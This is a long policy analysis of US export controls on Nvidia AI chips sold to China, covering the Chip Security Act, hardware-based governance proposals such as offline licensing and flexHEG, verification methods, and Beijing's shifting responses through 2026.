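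The 2026 versions would require the Commerce Department to rely on techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and Huizenga's amendment does not direct the department to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. These limits make the act easier to comply with, but older chips such as the H200 would probably be verified through inspections or attestations instead of location signals.

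The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that the mechanisms could create new security weaknesses and that location verification would be unreliable at scale. It compares the mechanisms to the Clipper chip, which the US government developed in the 1990s to let officials decrypt calls made on encrypted phones. An AT&T researcher found a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

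The comparison is limited because Clipper gave the government access to the content of conversations, while a location check needs only a signed reply and its arrival time. A badly written update could still let an attacker into the system, and a record of where thousands of AI chips are would be worth stealing. Huizenga's amendment requires the department to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only when it later considers stronger mechanisms.

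Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the act may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause does not prohibit the department from requiring such features under its other powers. Supporters of the act sometimes overstate this protection. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet, cites the clause in answer to Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and claims that the act explicitly forbids these features.

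### The act's place in the 2027 defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. By July 2026 they were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip technology and China, which Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

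Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for the chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of December 4, they had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

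According to Faisal, one of the accompanying measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Under that ban, Nvidia could not sell Blackwells in China even if it paid the 25 percent that Huang said it would accept. The other measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict foreign sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

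BIS could still license H200s under this package, unless Congress stepped in. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests the Commerce Department could still choose the method. If so, it could satisfy the act by having auditors periodically count the H200s in a Chinese data center, provided the owner gave them access.

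## Proposals to relax controls for chips with built-in governance features

The Chip Security Act would add a new duty to sales that BIS already permits. Since 2023, BIS and several groups of researchers have considered a different approach, which would let a company sell chips to buyers who cannot have ordinary ones if it builds those chips so that others can check or limit them. The condition for access to the market would be engineering work rather than a payment.

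Because of its clause on kill switches, the act would not require chips to slow down or stop when they lack permission to run. BIS would have to base such a requirement on its power to set the terms of licenses and exemptions.

### What BIS asked for in October 2023

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it also asked the public for technical solutions that could exempt a chip from them. It wanted chips that customers could use for small and medium-sized training runs but could not combine in large numbers to train a large model with dangerous capabilities.

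Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips. The chips could exchange data with each other at high speed, but data entering the product, leaving it, or both would be limited to 1 GB/s. For comparison, Nvidia's slowed-down A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 GB/s.

BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, how long they would take to reach the market and how many customers would want them. It did not promise an exemption for any design.

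### Market access as a reward

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published three months later, proposed that the Commerce Department specify a set of security features and commit to lighter controls on chips that had them. The proposal was modeled on advance market commitments, which governments have used to encourage vaccine development by guaranteeing a market before the product exists. The department could, for example, relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The plan would require no public money, since chipmakers would recover their costs from sales that the controls had blocked.

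Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* offered a later version with draft rule text. A January 2025 rule let a company in a middle tier of countries import computing power equal to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a license. The paper proposed cutting that limit to 200 in places at risk of smuggling, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. To earn the certification, a chipmaker would have to show either that BIS could regularly verify that the chip had not reached a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful for barred purposes. Either way, the protection would have to resist tampering or reveal it.

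Burga's version is cautious because it tightens the rules for ordinary chips and leaves the rules for certified chips unchanged, so controls would be no weaker than before if the features failed. It also has a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets that standard.

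But Burga would not relax controls on China in return for these features, because a determined state might defeat any of them. CNAS was more open to trying this with China, in stages and after substantial testing. BIS dropped the presumption of denial for the H200 in January 2026 without requiring any such feature.

### A chip that needs renewed authorization

In 2024, the research organization RAND published a study by Kulp and colleagues of two designs for limiting exported chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes both as part of a survey of 20 ways to govern computing power through hardware. One of RAND's designs is offline licensing, in which a chip works at full speed only while it holds a current license. The chip does not need a network connection, because its owner can obtain the license separately and load it. In outline, the process works like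 this:

1. The manufacturer builds into the chip a public key that can recognize the license issuer's signature.
2. When the owner needs a license, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, decides whether the owner is still entitled to use the chip.
4. If so, the issuer signs a license containing the random number and a fixed allowance of computing work.
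5. The chip checks the signature and starts work, and a meter counts down the allowance.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down until the owner loads a new license.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license or copying one from another chip. In RAND's version, a chip without a license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. If the licenses lapsed on all 580,000 H200s that BIS approved for Chinese companies, they would together have the computing power of 5,800 licensed H200s.

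Offline licensing would give the US government power over chips after delivery, which an ordinary export license does not. But the issuer has to know when to refuse a license. If Alibaba gave 1,000 chips to a military contractor and kept requesting licenses for them, an issuer unaware of the transfer would have no reason to refuse. Offline licensing therefore works best with a check on who has the chips. For example, the issuer could require the owner to produce a random sample of the chips before it renews licenses for the rest.

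### A chip that works at high speed only in a fixed group

RAND's other design, the fixed set, is close to BIS's 2023 example. It limits how many chips an owner can combine:

1. Before export, the manufacturer assigns each chip to a set and gives it a secret key, stored in a part of the chip that resists tampering.
2. When two chips connect, each proves its identity with a cryptographic signature.
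3. If both belong to the same set, they exchange data at full speed.
4. Otherwise, the connection is limited to a low speed, such as 1 GB/s.

Large training runs spread a model across many chips, which must constantly share results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on several sets of chips, and each set has to send out 200 gigabytes of updates after every training step. Sending the updates would take half a second at 400 GB/s but 200 seconds at 1 GB/s, which would leave the chips idle most of the time.

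A developer confined to one set of 256 H200s could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about a year and a half, with the chips running at 40 percent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with that many operations poses systemic risk. The owner could also run finished models on the set without difficulty, so the design would do almost nothing to stop a military laboratory from using someone else's model.

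The fixed set has one large advantage over offline licensing and most forms of inspection, which is that it limits training equally for Alibaba and for a smuggler, without anyone needing to know who has the chips.

Its main weakness is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication. If the sets in the example exchanged updates once every 500 steps, the 200-second delay would average 0.4 seconds per step. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He also found no published analysis of which speed limit would block the largest training runs without hindering other scientific computing.

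CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes letting the exporter update the limits as training methods change. This would keep the design useful for longer but also give the exporter continuing control over chips it had sold.

Repairs would need some outside control in any case, because someone would have to authorize each replacement chip to join the set. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a set of 256 would need roughly one new chip a year.

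### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Offline licensing and the fixed set each enforce one rule, and changing that rule could require designing a new chip. In *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more general system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In 2025, they developed it in a three-part series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

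A flexHEG device has a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip. Both sit inside a sealed enclosure, and everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables itself.

The guarantee processor can keep signed records of what the AI chip has done. These could show how much computing a training run used, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or which data went into the model, without revealing the model or the data. The processor can also enforce rules, for instance by blocking unauthorized large training runs. Because it runs ordinary software, its operators can change the rules without replacing the hardware.

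Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *Part III* of the series that checking claims about exported chips may be one of the earliest uses of such devices between states. A Chinese buyer could prove that its chips had complied with the license terms, and if it stopped providing proof, the US government could block further sales. The devices could also enforce the terms directly, by requiring renewed licenses or by working only near trusted servers.

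They do not expect any rule on the chip to detect malicious use in general. A company searching its own software for vulnerabilities performs much the same computation as an attacker searching someone else's. The guarantee processor can monitor the computation but has no reliable way to determine what the user will do with the result.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also require each side to be confident that the other had not hidden a flaw in the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest designs that are open to inspection, with the two sides explaining every choice to each other. If that failed, two measures could let each side trust the device without trusting the other's parts. Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Each could also build one of two nested enclosures.

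Inspectors would test a sample from the factory. If they took one device in 1,000 apart and a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

With ten altered devices, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Sampling would therefore help against large-scale cheating, such as equipping a secret data center. It would be far less useful against the theft of a powerful model, which might require only one altered device.

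An agreement would also have to deal with the millions of AI chips that lack these features, because a country could otherwise use them for forbidden training. This may be why plans for international agreements rely more on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on connection speed, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

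### Checking location, user and use within about a year

BIS could verify much of what a license condition has to establish without a new kind of chip. Avellar and Grunewald sorted their ten near-term methods by whether they check where a chip is, who acquires or uses it, or what it is used for. They wrote for export enforcement officials and did not propose relaxing any controls. But BIS could make several of these methods a condition of an H200 license, and the methods are a useful standard for judging more ambitious designs.

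| What it checks | Method | Who could carry it out | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing chips through shipping documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| Location | On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High |
| Location | Video from fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Location | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Location | Random return request | Auditor or BIS | High |
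| Location | Response time to trusted servers | Chipmaker sets it up; exporter or user runs the checks | High |
| User | Deeper customer screening | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| User | Audit of the exporter's screening | Auditor and BIS | Medium |
| Use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor, using declarations the seller collects | Low |
| Use | Audit of computing power supplied to cloud customers | Cloud provider compiles records; auditor or BIS reviews them | Medium |

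The ratings are the authors' own judgments, made with both state-backed buyers and commercial smugglers in mind. No method for checking users or uses is rated high. These are harder to check than the location of a physical chip, because a company can hide its owners behind other companies and misdescribe its work.

To check users, exporters filling high-risk orders would collect details of a customer's owners, directors and subsidiaries, then use specialized software to search corporate records for links to restricted organizations. This goes further than the H200 terms, under which the exporter passes on the buyer's description of how it screens customers. Because the check would take place before the sale, it would not detect a customer that later changed hands or began renting to someone else.

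The audit of cloud customers addresses remote access more directly. A provider would calculate how much computing each customer had used:

operations used = top speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that rented 1,000 H200s for 30 days and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. The provider would report such totals twice a year and support them with billing records. If BIS set a limit, a customer could try to evade it by splitting its rentals among five companies, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

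These totals would show how much computing a customer used, but not what for. Some of the most worrying uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an unusually large amount. The provider also compiles the records, which is a serious weakness if it is a Chinese company under pressure to protect a military customer. Power readings or an outside audit could expose crude falsification, but the auditor would need access to the data center or its systems.

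Exporters and private auditors would do most of this work because BIS cannot do it alone. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not think even that would fully close its resource gap.

### What could still be added to an H200

An H200 that Nvidia has already made could have some of these protections, though not the strongest.

| Proposal | What it would secure | Readiness | Possible on a finished H200? |
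|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term checks | Evidence about location, users or amounts of computing | About a year | Yes for most; uncertain for location signals |
| Offline licensing through firmware | Power to slow a chip after delivery | About a year, by a 2024 estimate | Probably, if Nvidia installs it before export |
| Offline licensing built into the chip | The same power, with better protection against tampering | Needs research and a new chip | No |
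| Fixed set | A limit on the size of training runs | Speculative | No, except through outside network equipment |
| FlexHEG | Proof of what a chip has done; enforcement of agreed rules | Several years for high security | Only by adding new hardware around the chip |

Inspections, return requests and audits work on any chip with a serial number. It is less certain which chips can support location signals. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell. This suggests that the H200 could support location signals but that Nvidia has focused on newer chips.

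*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. The H200 probably has at least some of them. Ansari notes that Nvidia gives each H100 a permanent key and the chip checks its firmware for a valid signature when it starts. Nvidia would have to install the new firmware before export, because a Chinese company that already has unrestricted H200s has no reason to load firmware that lets someone else slow them down.

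Firmware offers weaker protection than a purpose-built design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure, and proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across future chips. Each block would check for a valid license and control circuitry that the chip needs to function. According to Ansari, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The time needed to design and test a new chip is a much bigger obstacle than the space the blocks would take up.

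CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. In April 2026, Ansari rated built-in off-switches as needing research and said new chips would take about four more years to spread widely enough. If a company began now, it could have a secure chip between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and such chips would become common between 2032 and 2034. By then, manufacturing may be less concentrated in the few allied countries that could now agree to require these features.

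### Tampering

A buyer who physically possesses a chip has time and privacy to tamper with it, and perhaps a state's help. CNAS acknowledges that companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand such an opponent. Researchers repeatedly found ways around a protected area that Intel built into its processors, according to Ansari.

Supporters answer that the protection need only make cheating expensive or visible. Burga's draft rule would require the cost of defeating a feature to rise with the number of chips, so that defeating it on one chip would not also defeat it on the next 10,000. This is a reasonable standard for physical attacks. A software flaw is more dangerous because an owner could exploit it on every chip until the manufacturer fixed it. Offline licensing has an advantage here because the issuer can refuse to renew a license until the owner installs the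 fix.

Ansari compares tamper-evident features to the seals nuclear inspectors use, which do not stop anyone from opening a container but show that someone has. A seal is useful only if someone examines it, and American inspectors have trouble getting into Chinese data centers. Random requests to return chips could solve part of that problem, because technicians outside China could check the chips for damage.

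### New security holes

The ability to slow down chips also makes a licensing system a target for attack. If an attack or a technical failure stopped the issuer from sending licenses, every chip that depended on them would eventually slow down. Longer licenses would protect customers from such interruptions, but they would also give smugglers more time to use a diverted chip at full speed, up to a year with a one-year license compared with up to 30 days with a 30-day license.

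CNAS points out that similar features are already common and often make devices safer. Apple's phones use one to block unauthorized software, and Google uses another to check that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which Ansari compares to RAND's licensing design. These examples show that companies can build such features and that customers will accept them, but these customers benefit from the protection, and few face a foreign government that wants to exploit it. CNAS also wants public prizes for finding weaknesses before anyone depends on the features. Such prizes would be more persuasive than assurances from the manufacturer.

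### Lost sales

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that building enforcement into chips could push customers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe toward other suppliers. Companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel might gain business because their chips raise fewer political concerns, even if the chips are no better.

The features could also help some customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chip owners could use reliable location reports to prove they had not passed chips to restricted buyers, which would make compliance easier. A Malaysian data center that struggles to get chips because its neighbors smuggle them would have good reason to want that proof.

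When CNAS proposed its bargain, Chinese companies had no other way to buy the chips, so their choice would have been between a limited chip and no chip. That changed for the H200 when BIS began licensing the ordinary version. Nvidia would now be spending money to make a less attractive version for customers who can already buy the ordinary one, if Beijing lets them.

Relaxing controls in exchange for built-in governance features still makes sense for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia wants to sell in China but BIS does not license for sale there. The AI Overwatch Act's proposed ban would last at least 18 months, which is also CNAS's shortest estimate for developing secure hardware. Congress or BIS could use that time to commit to which features a chip would need for export afterwards. Without that commitment, a chipmaker would be paying for research with no assurance that it could sell the resulting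 chips in China.

### Who holds the keys

With offline licensing, a Chinese buyer would have to trust an American company or agency to keep renewing its licenses. The buyer might obey every term and still lose the use of its chips in an unrelated trade dispute. A critical blog post, struct (2024), compares the RAND and CNAS designs to digital rights management, the technology that lets publishers control how customers use films and software they have bought. Ansari considers this objection political and thinks many states would refuse to give one country such leverage.

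Several states could share the power to renew licenses, an approach that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also mentions. Sharing works poorly between only two rivals. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve each renewal, either could still shut the chips down by refusing. If one approval were enough, Beijing could keep a diverted chip running. Requiring approval from a majority of several countries might avoid both problems, provided China trusted enough of the others. Ansari rates shared control over training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would take part.

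The buyer has less to fear from a rule that nobody can change after the sale. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind all users equally from discretionary powers to restrict a particular user's chips. A permanent speed limit on a fixed set would be the first kind of rule. The buyer would know what it was getting, and the US government could not take it away later. However, the government also could not tighten the limit when training methods improved or disable a set that reached the Chinese military.

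## How Beijing responded to the fee and to chip tracking

A US license does not require anyone in China to buy a chip. On July 31, 2025, before the fee became public, Chinese regulators demanded that Nvidia explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Over the next 16 months, the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20, blocked the H200 at customs, admitted small numbers of H200s and then held back approvals again. The US government did not require tracking on either chip.

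### The summons of July 2025

Beijing reacted mildly when Huang announced in mid-July that H20 sales would resume. The foreign ministry repeated its usual criticism of countries that politicize trade and technology, according to *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device.

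The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds for suspicion: American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature." It did not name the lawmakers or the experts. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) links the summons to Representative Foster's tracking proposal of May 2025 and to Trump's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons. The plan recommended exploring location verification "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern."

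The Action Plan's proposal was meant to find chips smuggled into countries such as China, not chips like the H20, and the Chip Security Act probably would not have covered the H20 either. But a Chinese official could reasonably worry about what Nvidia might add to its chips later if Congress demanded it. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers could use hidden functions to control devices or collect data. It suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for the most sensitive positions.

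The summons imposed no penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum company fine for the violations at issue at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The larger danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023, the same regulator reviewed the American memory chipmaker Micron for 51 days and failed it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

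### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contain no backdoors and give no one a way to access or control them remotely. For the H20, this denial is consistent with Teter's later testimony that the company did not know where every controlled chip was.

However, a company's assurance could not settle the matter for the regulator. Engineers can test a chip for known weaknesses, but they cannot easily prove that a design with billions of transistors has no hidden function. American officials would face the same difficulty if they had to rely on reports from Chinese-designed hardware.

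Nvidia's recent conduct gives Beijing better grounds for suspicion than it had in 2025. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software, which shows that it will make tracking a condition of business when Washington is worried about diversion. The software is not a backdoor, because customers know they are running it.

### Guidance against the H20

In the several weeks before August 12, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) said the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by either state enterprises or private companies.

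Huang seemed surprised by reports of this resistance. He said Chinese authorities had asked him to help secure the H20 licenses, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Breaks Silence On Talks With Trump*. China's commerce ministry had denied that Washington released the chip at China's request. Perhaps different officials wanted different things, or Beijing wanted the chips but did not want to admit it, since Washington could then ask for more in return.

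Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism of the H20 also rose after US officials Bessent and Lutnick said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips and Beijing wanted it to succeed, so these remarks made the H20 embarrassing to buy.

Chinese companies mostly stopped buying Nvidia's H20, and its sales fell by almost 99 percent between the quarters that ended in April and October 2025. Kress blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China," according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

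### The customs block on the H200

Because the H200 is much faster than the H20, Beijing had more to lose by refusing it. When reporters asked Huang in early December 2025 whether Chinese authorities would let companies buy the H200, he said, "We don't know. We have no clue" (Taipei Times (2025)).

In January 2026, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country. According to CNAS, officials also told technology companies not to buy the chip "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for universities and research and development. Officials did not publish a ban. CNAS compares this to China's 2021 fertilizer controls, under which officials used customs inspections to tighten or loosen exports without changing a formal rule.

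According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Chinese companies still needed the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, to approve each purchase. Each H200 sale therefore required approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May, but Beijing's approvals did not follow.

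### The first deliveries

Beijing began to relent in July 2026. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that it planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s and told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek to expect approvals. Each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip could not do the job. Analysts described the policy as a compromise that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved their products.

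In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. It told them they could ship to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

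Permission to ship the chips to Hong Kong may be worth much less than it appears because the city does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the remaining 90,000 chips in one company's allowance would need up to 63 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. If several companies tried to use their full allowances there, they would need hundreds of megawatts.

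Beijing was now setting its own conditions on the same chips. Buyers had to show a need for them, and most of the chips had to stay in a particular place. Beijing could enforce the location condition at the mainland's customs border, without any signal from the chips.

### What Nvidia expected to sell

Nvidia has avoided promising investors any revenue from these sales. In August 2025, it left the H20 out of its forecast. In August 2026, after the first H200s had been delivered, it forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter, plus or minus 2 percent, assuming none from data-center computing chips in China.

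The forecast was consistent with Nvidia's experience at that point. The first H200 shipments had contributed less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue of about $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. At the illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion.

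The forecast was too low. Taylor found $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for that quarter, slightly more than the $2.16 billion margin of error on the whole forecast but only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported. Nvidia again assumed no revenue from China for the following quarter, which was prudent because shipments had stopped by November.

### What Chinese buyers did instead

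Many Chinese companies used domestic chips. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) asked whether the August deliveries had come too late for Nvidia, under a headline saying that "homemade chips corner the China market." Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

Domestic chips were still in short supply. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing production capacity at SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. The committee opposes chip sales to China, but Chinese analysts also describe a shortage. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told Feng's newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

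Huang gave a different assessment in May 2026, after traveling to Beijing with Trump, saying China had "all the chips they need," according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. The claim supports his longstanding argument that US controls only strengthen Chinese competitors, but it is hard to reconcile with Beijing's decision two months later to let companies import a foreign chip if they could show they needed it.

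Other companies rented computing power abroad. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Developers who rent this way don't need a Chinese import permit, and the chips' owner avoids the 25 percent duty if the chips go directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

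Chinese companies that rent computing abroad accept the risk that a foreign cloud provider will measure their use or cut off their access, and that American officials will inspect the site, which they can often do with the local government's help. These companies might also accept some checks at home, though their government could still forbid it.

### Which motives fit the evidence

Beijing's policy changed several times while the American terms for the H200 stayed much the same:

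| Period | Chip | US charge | US tracking requirement | Chinese government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 | None announced | None | Summons of Nvidia |
| August–October 2025 | H20 | 15 percent expected; Nvidia did not pay | None | Notices discouraging use |
| January 2026 | H200 | 25 percent duty | None | Customs block |
| August 2026 | H200 | 25 percent duty | None | Small deliveries to the mainland; most chips kept outside |
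| November 2026 | H200 | 25 percent duty | None | Import approvals held back |

Fear of surveillance best explains the summons and why the guidance against using the H20 was especially strong for government work. To protect Huawei's sales, Beijing would not have needed to treat government work differently, since a commercial customer is worth as much to Huawei as a government office. But fear of surveillance does not explain the Hong Kong policy well, because a chip with a hidden shutdown function could be switched off in Hong Kong as easily as in Shenzhen. Keeping such chips off the mainland might still reduce the risk to critical infrastructure there.

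Protection of domestic chipmakers fits more of Beijing's conduct. It explains why buyers had to rule out Chinese chips before buying American ones, and why most H200s had to stay off the mainland. It also explains why Beijing would refuse good chips during a shortage, since the shortage guarantees Huawei customers for everything it can make. CNAS argues that uncertainty about imports keeps demand flowing to Huawei and leaves Beijing free to cut off American chips once it no longer needs them. Beijing's willingness to admit 20,000 H200s suggests that it was trying to limit the damage to AI developers while still protecting domestic chipmakers.

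The evidence that Beijing was bargaining is weaker. CNAS thought the January block would give Beijing leverage before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April, and Beijing did loosen its policy after Trump's visit. But it waited until July, admitted few chips and was holding back approvals again by November. If Beijing had blocked the chips mainly to win concessions at the summit, it would have had less reason to keep restricting them afterwards. This motive is still difficult to rule out, because Beijing may have wanted leverage for later meetings.

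Price is the explanation with the least support. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars of H20s before the April 2025 license requirement, and they bought H200s when Beijing allowed it, even with the 25 percent duty in force. They might have ordered more at a lower price, but they would still have needed import permits.

### Did China object to the fee?

There is little sign that Beijing objected to the fee itself. The summons came ten days before news of the 15 percent arrangement, and the notices to companies had probably begun by then too. The regulator complained about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia never paid the 15 percent on the H20, so the fee did not raise its costs, although it could have affected the prices Nvidia quoted while its lawyers were resisting payment.

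The H200 is a better test because importers do pay the 25 percent duty on it. Beijing blocked the chip in January, admitted some in the summer and restricted it again in the autumn, while the duty stayed the same. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) attributes the low sales to both governments' control over the flow of chips. Chinese officials may dislike a charge that sends money to the US Treasury, but they have let companies buy chips that carry it.

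### Was verification the obstacle?

Beijing refused H200s that had no tracking requirement, so tracking cannot have been the only obstacle. Even if Washington left verification out of the license terms, US companies could still sell very few chips. This weakens the argument that the United States had to give up tracking to keep the Chinese market open, because the market was closed for most of 2026 anyway.

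This does not mean Beijing would accept tracking. A government can have two reasons to refuse a chip, each sufficient on its own, and removing one does not show how strong the other is. The Chinese regulator also suspected that the H20 had tracking functions, though no American law required them, so Beijing may never have believed these chips were free of surveillance. An explicit mandate would confirm that suspicion and help officials who favor Huawei win the argument.

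The companies' position differs from the government's. ByteDance and Alibaba were willing to negotiate over the H200's security terms, although Teter warned that detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms. This suggests that buyers would accept some disclosure requirements if the chips were good enough and the requirements did little harm to their business.

Beijing's response may also depend on the form of verification. The July 2025 summons concerned functions inside the chip that an American company might control. Beijing could object less to a random request to return a few chips to Hong Kong for inspection, because Chinese customs officers could supervise the process. It could also object more, if it saw any American check on a Chinese data center as an intrusion.

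Washington has not publicly offered China a much better chip in return for verification, so nobody knows how Beijing would weigh one against the other. The H20 was a weakened chip, and the H200 was already a generation old when Trump approved it. A Blackwell chip with location checks would be harder to refuse, especially while Chinese factories cannot meet demand.

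## Why the payment was adopted before verification

The US government has not tested whether China would accept a better chip with location checks. In 2025 it asked for a share of the revenue instead. Trump announced a percentage for the H20 in August and another for the H200 in December, each time before BIS had published any security terms for the sale.

Officials announced a payment before they set security terms, but Nvidia never paid the 15 percent, and no published rule required a payment until Trump imposed the 25 percent duty in January 2026. BIS issued its security terms the same week. This section therefore has to explain both why officials settled the price first and why, almost a year later, BIS has still published no requirement for checks on licensed chips inside China.

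### What officials were discussing in 2025

| Date | Payment | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | None announced | Trump's AI Action Plan recommends exploring location verification |
| August 5, 2025 | None announced | A White House official says the government is discussing changes to chips |
| August 6–11, 2025 | Huang meets Trump; Trump confirms 15 percent | The Commerce Department starts issuing H20 licenses, with no public tracking requirement |
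| December 3–8, 2025 | Huang meets Trump; Trump announces 25 percent | Trump promises security conditions without describing them |
| January 13–15, 2026 | The 25 percent duty takes effect | BIS requires testing and customer screening but not inspections in China |
| Early 2026 | Duty in force | Kessler gives Nvidia proposed national security conditions |

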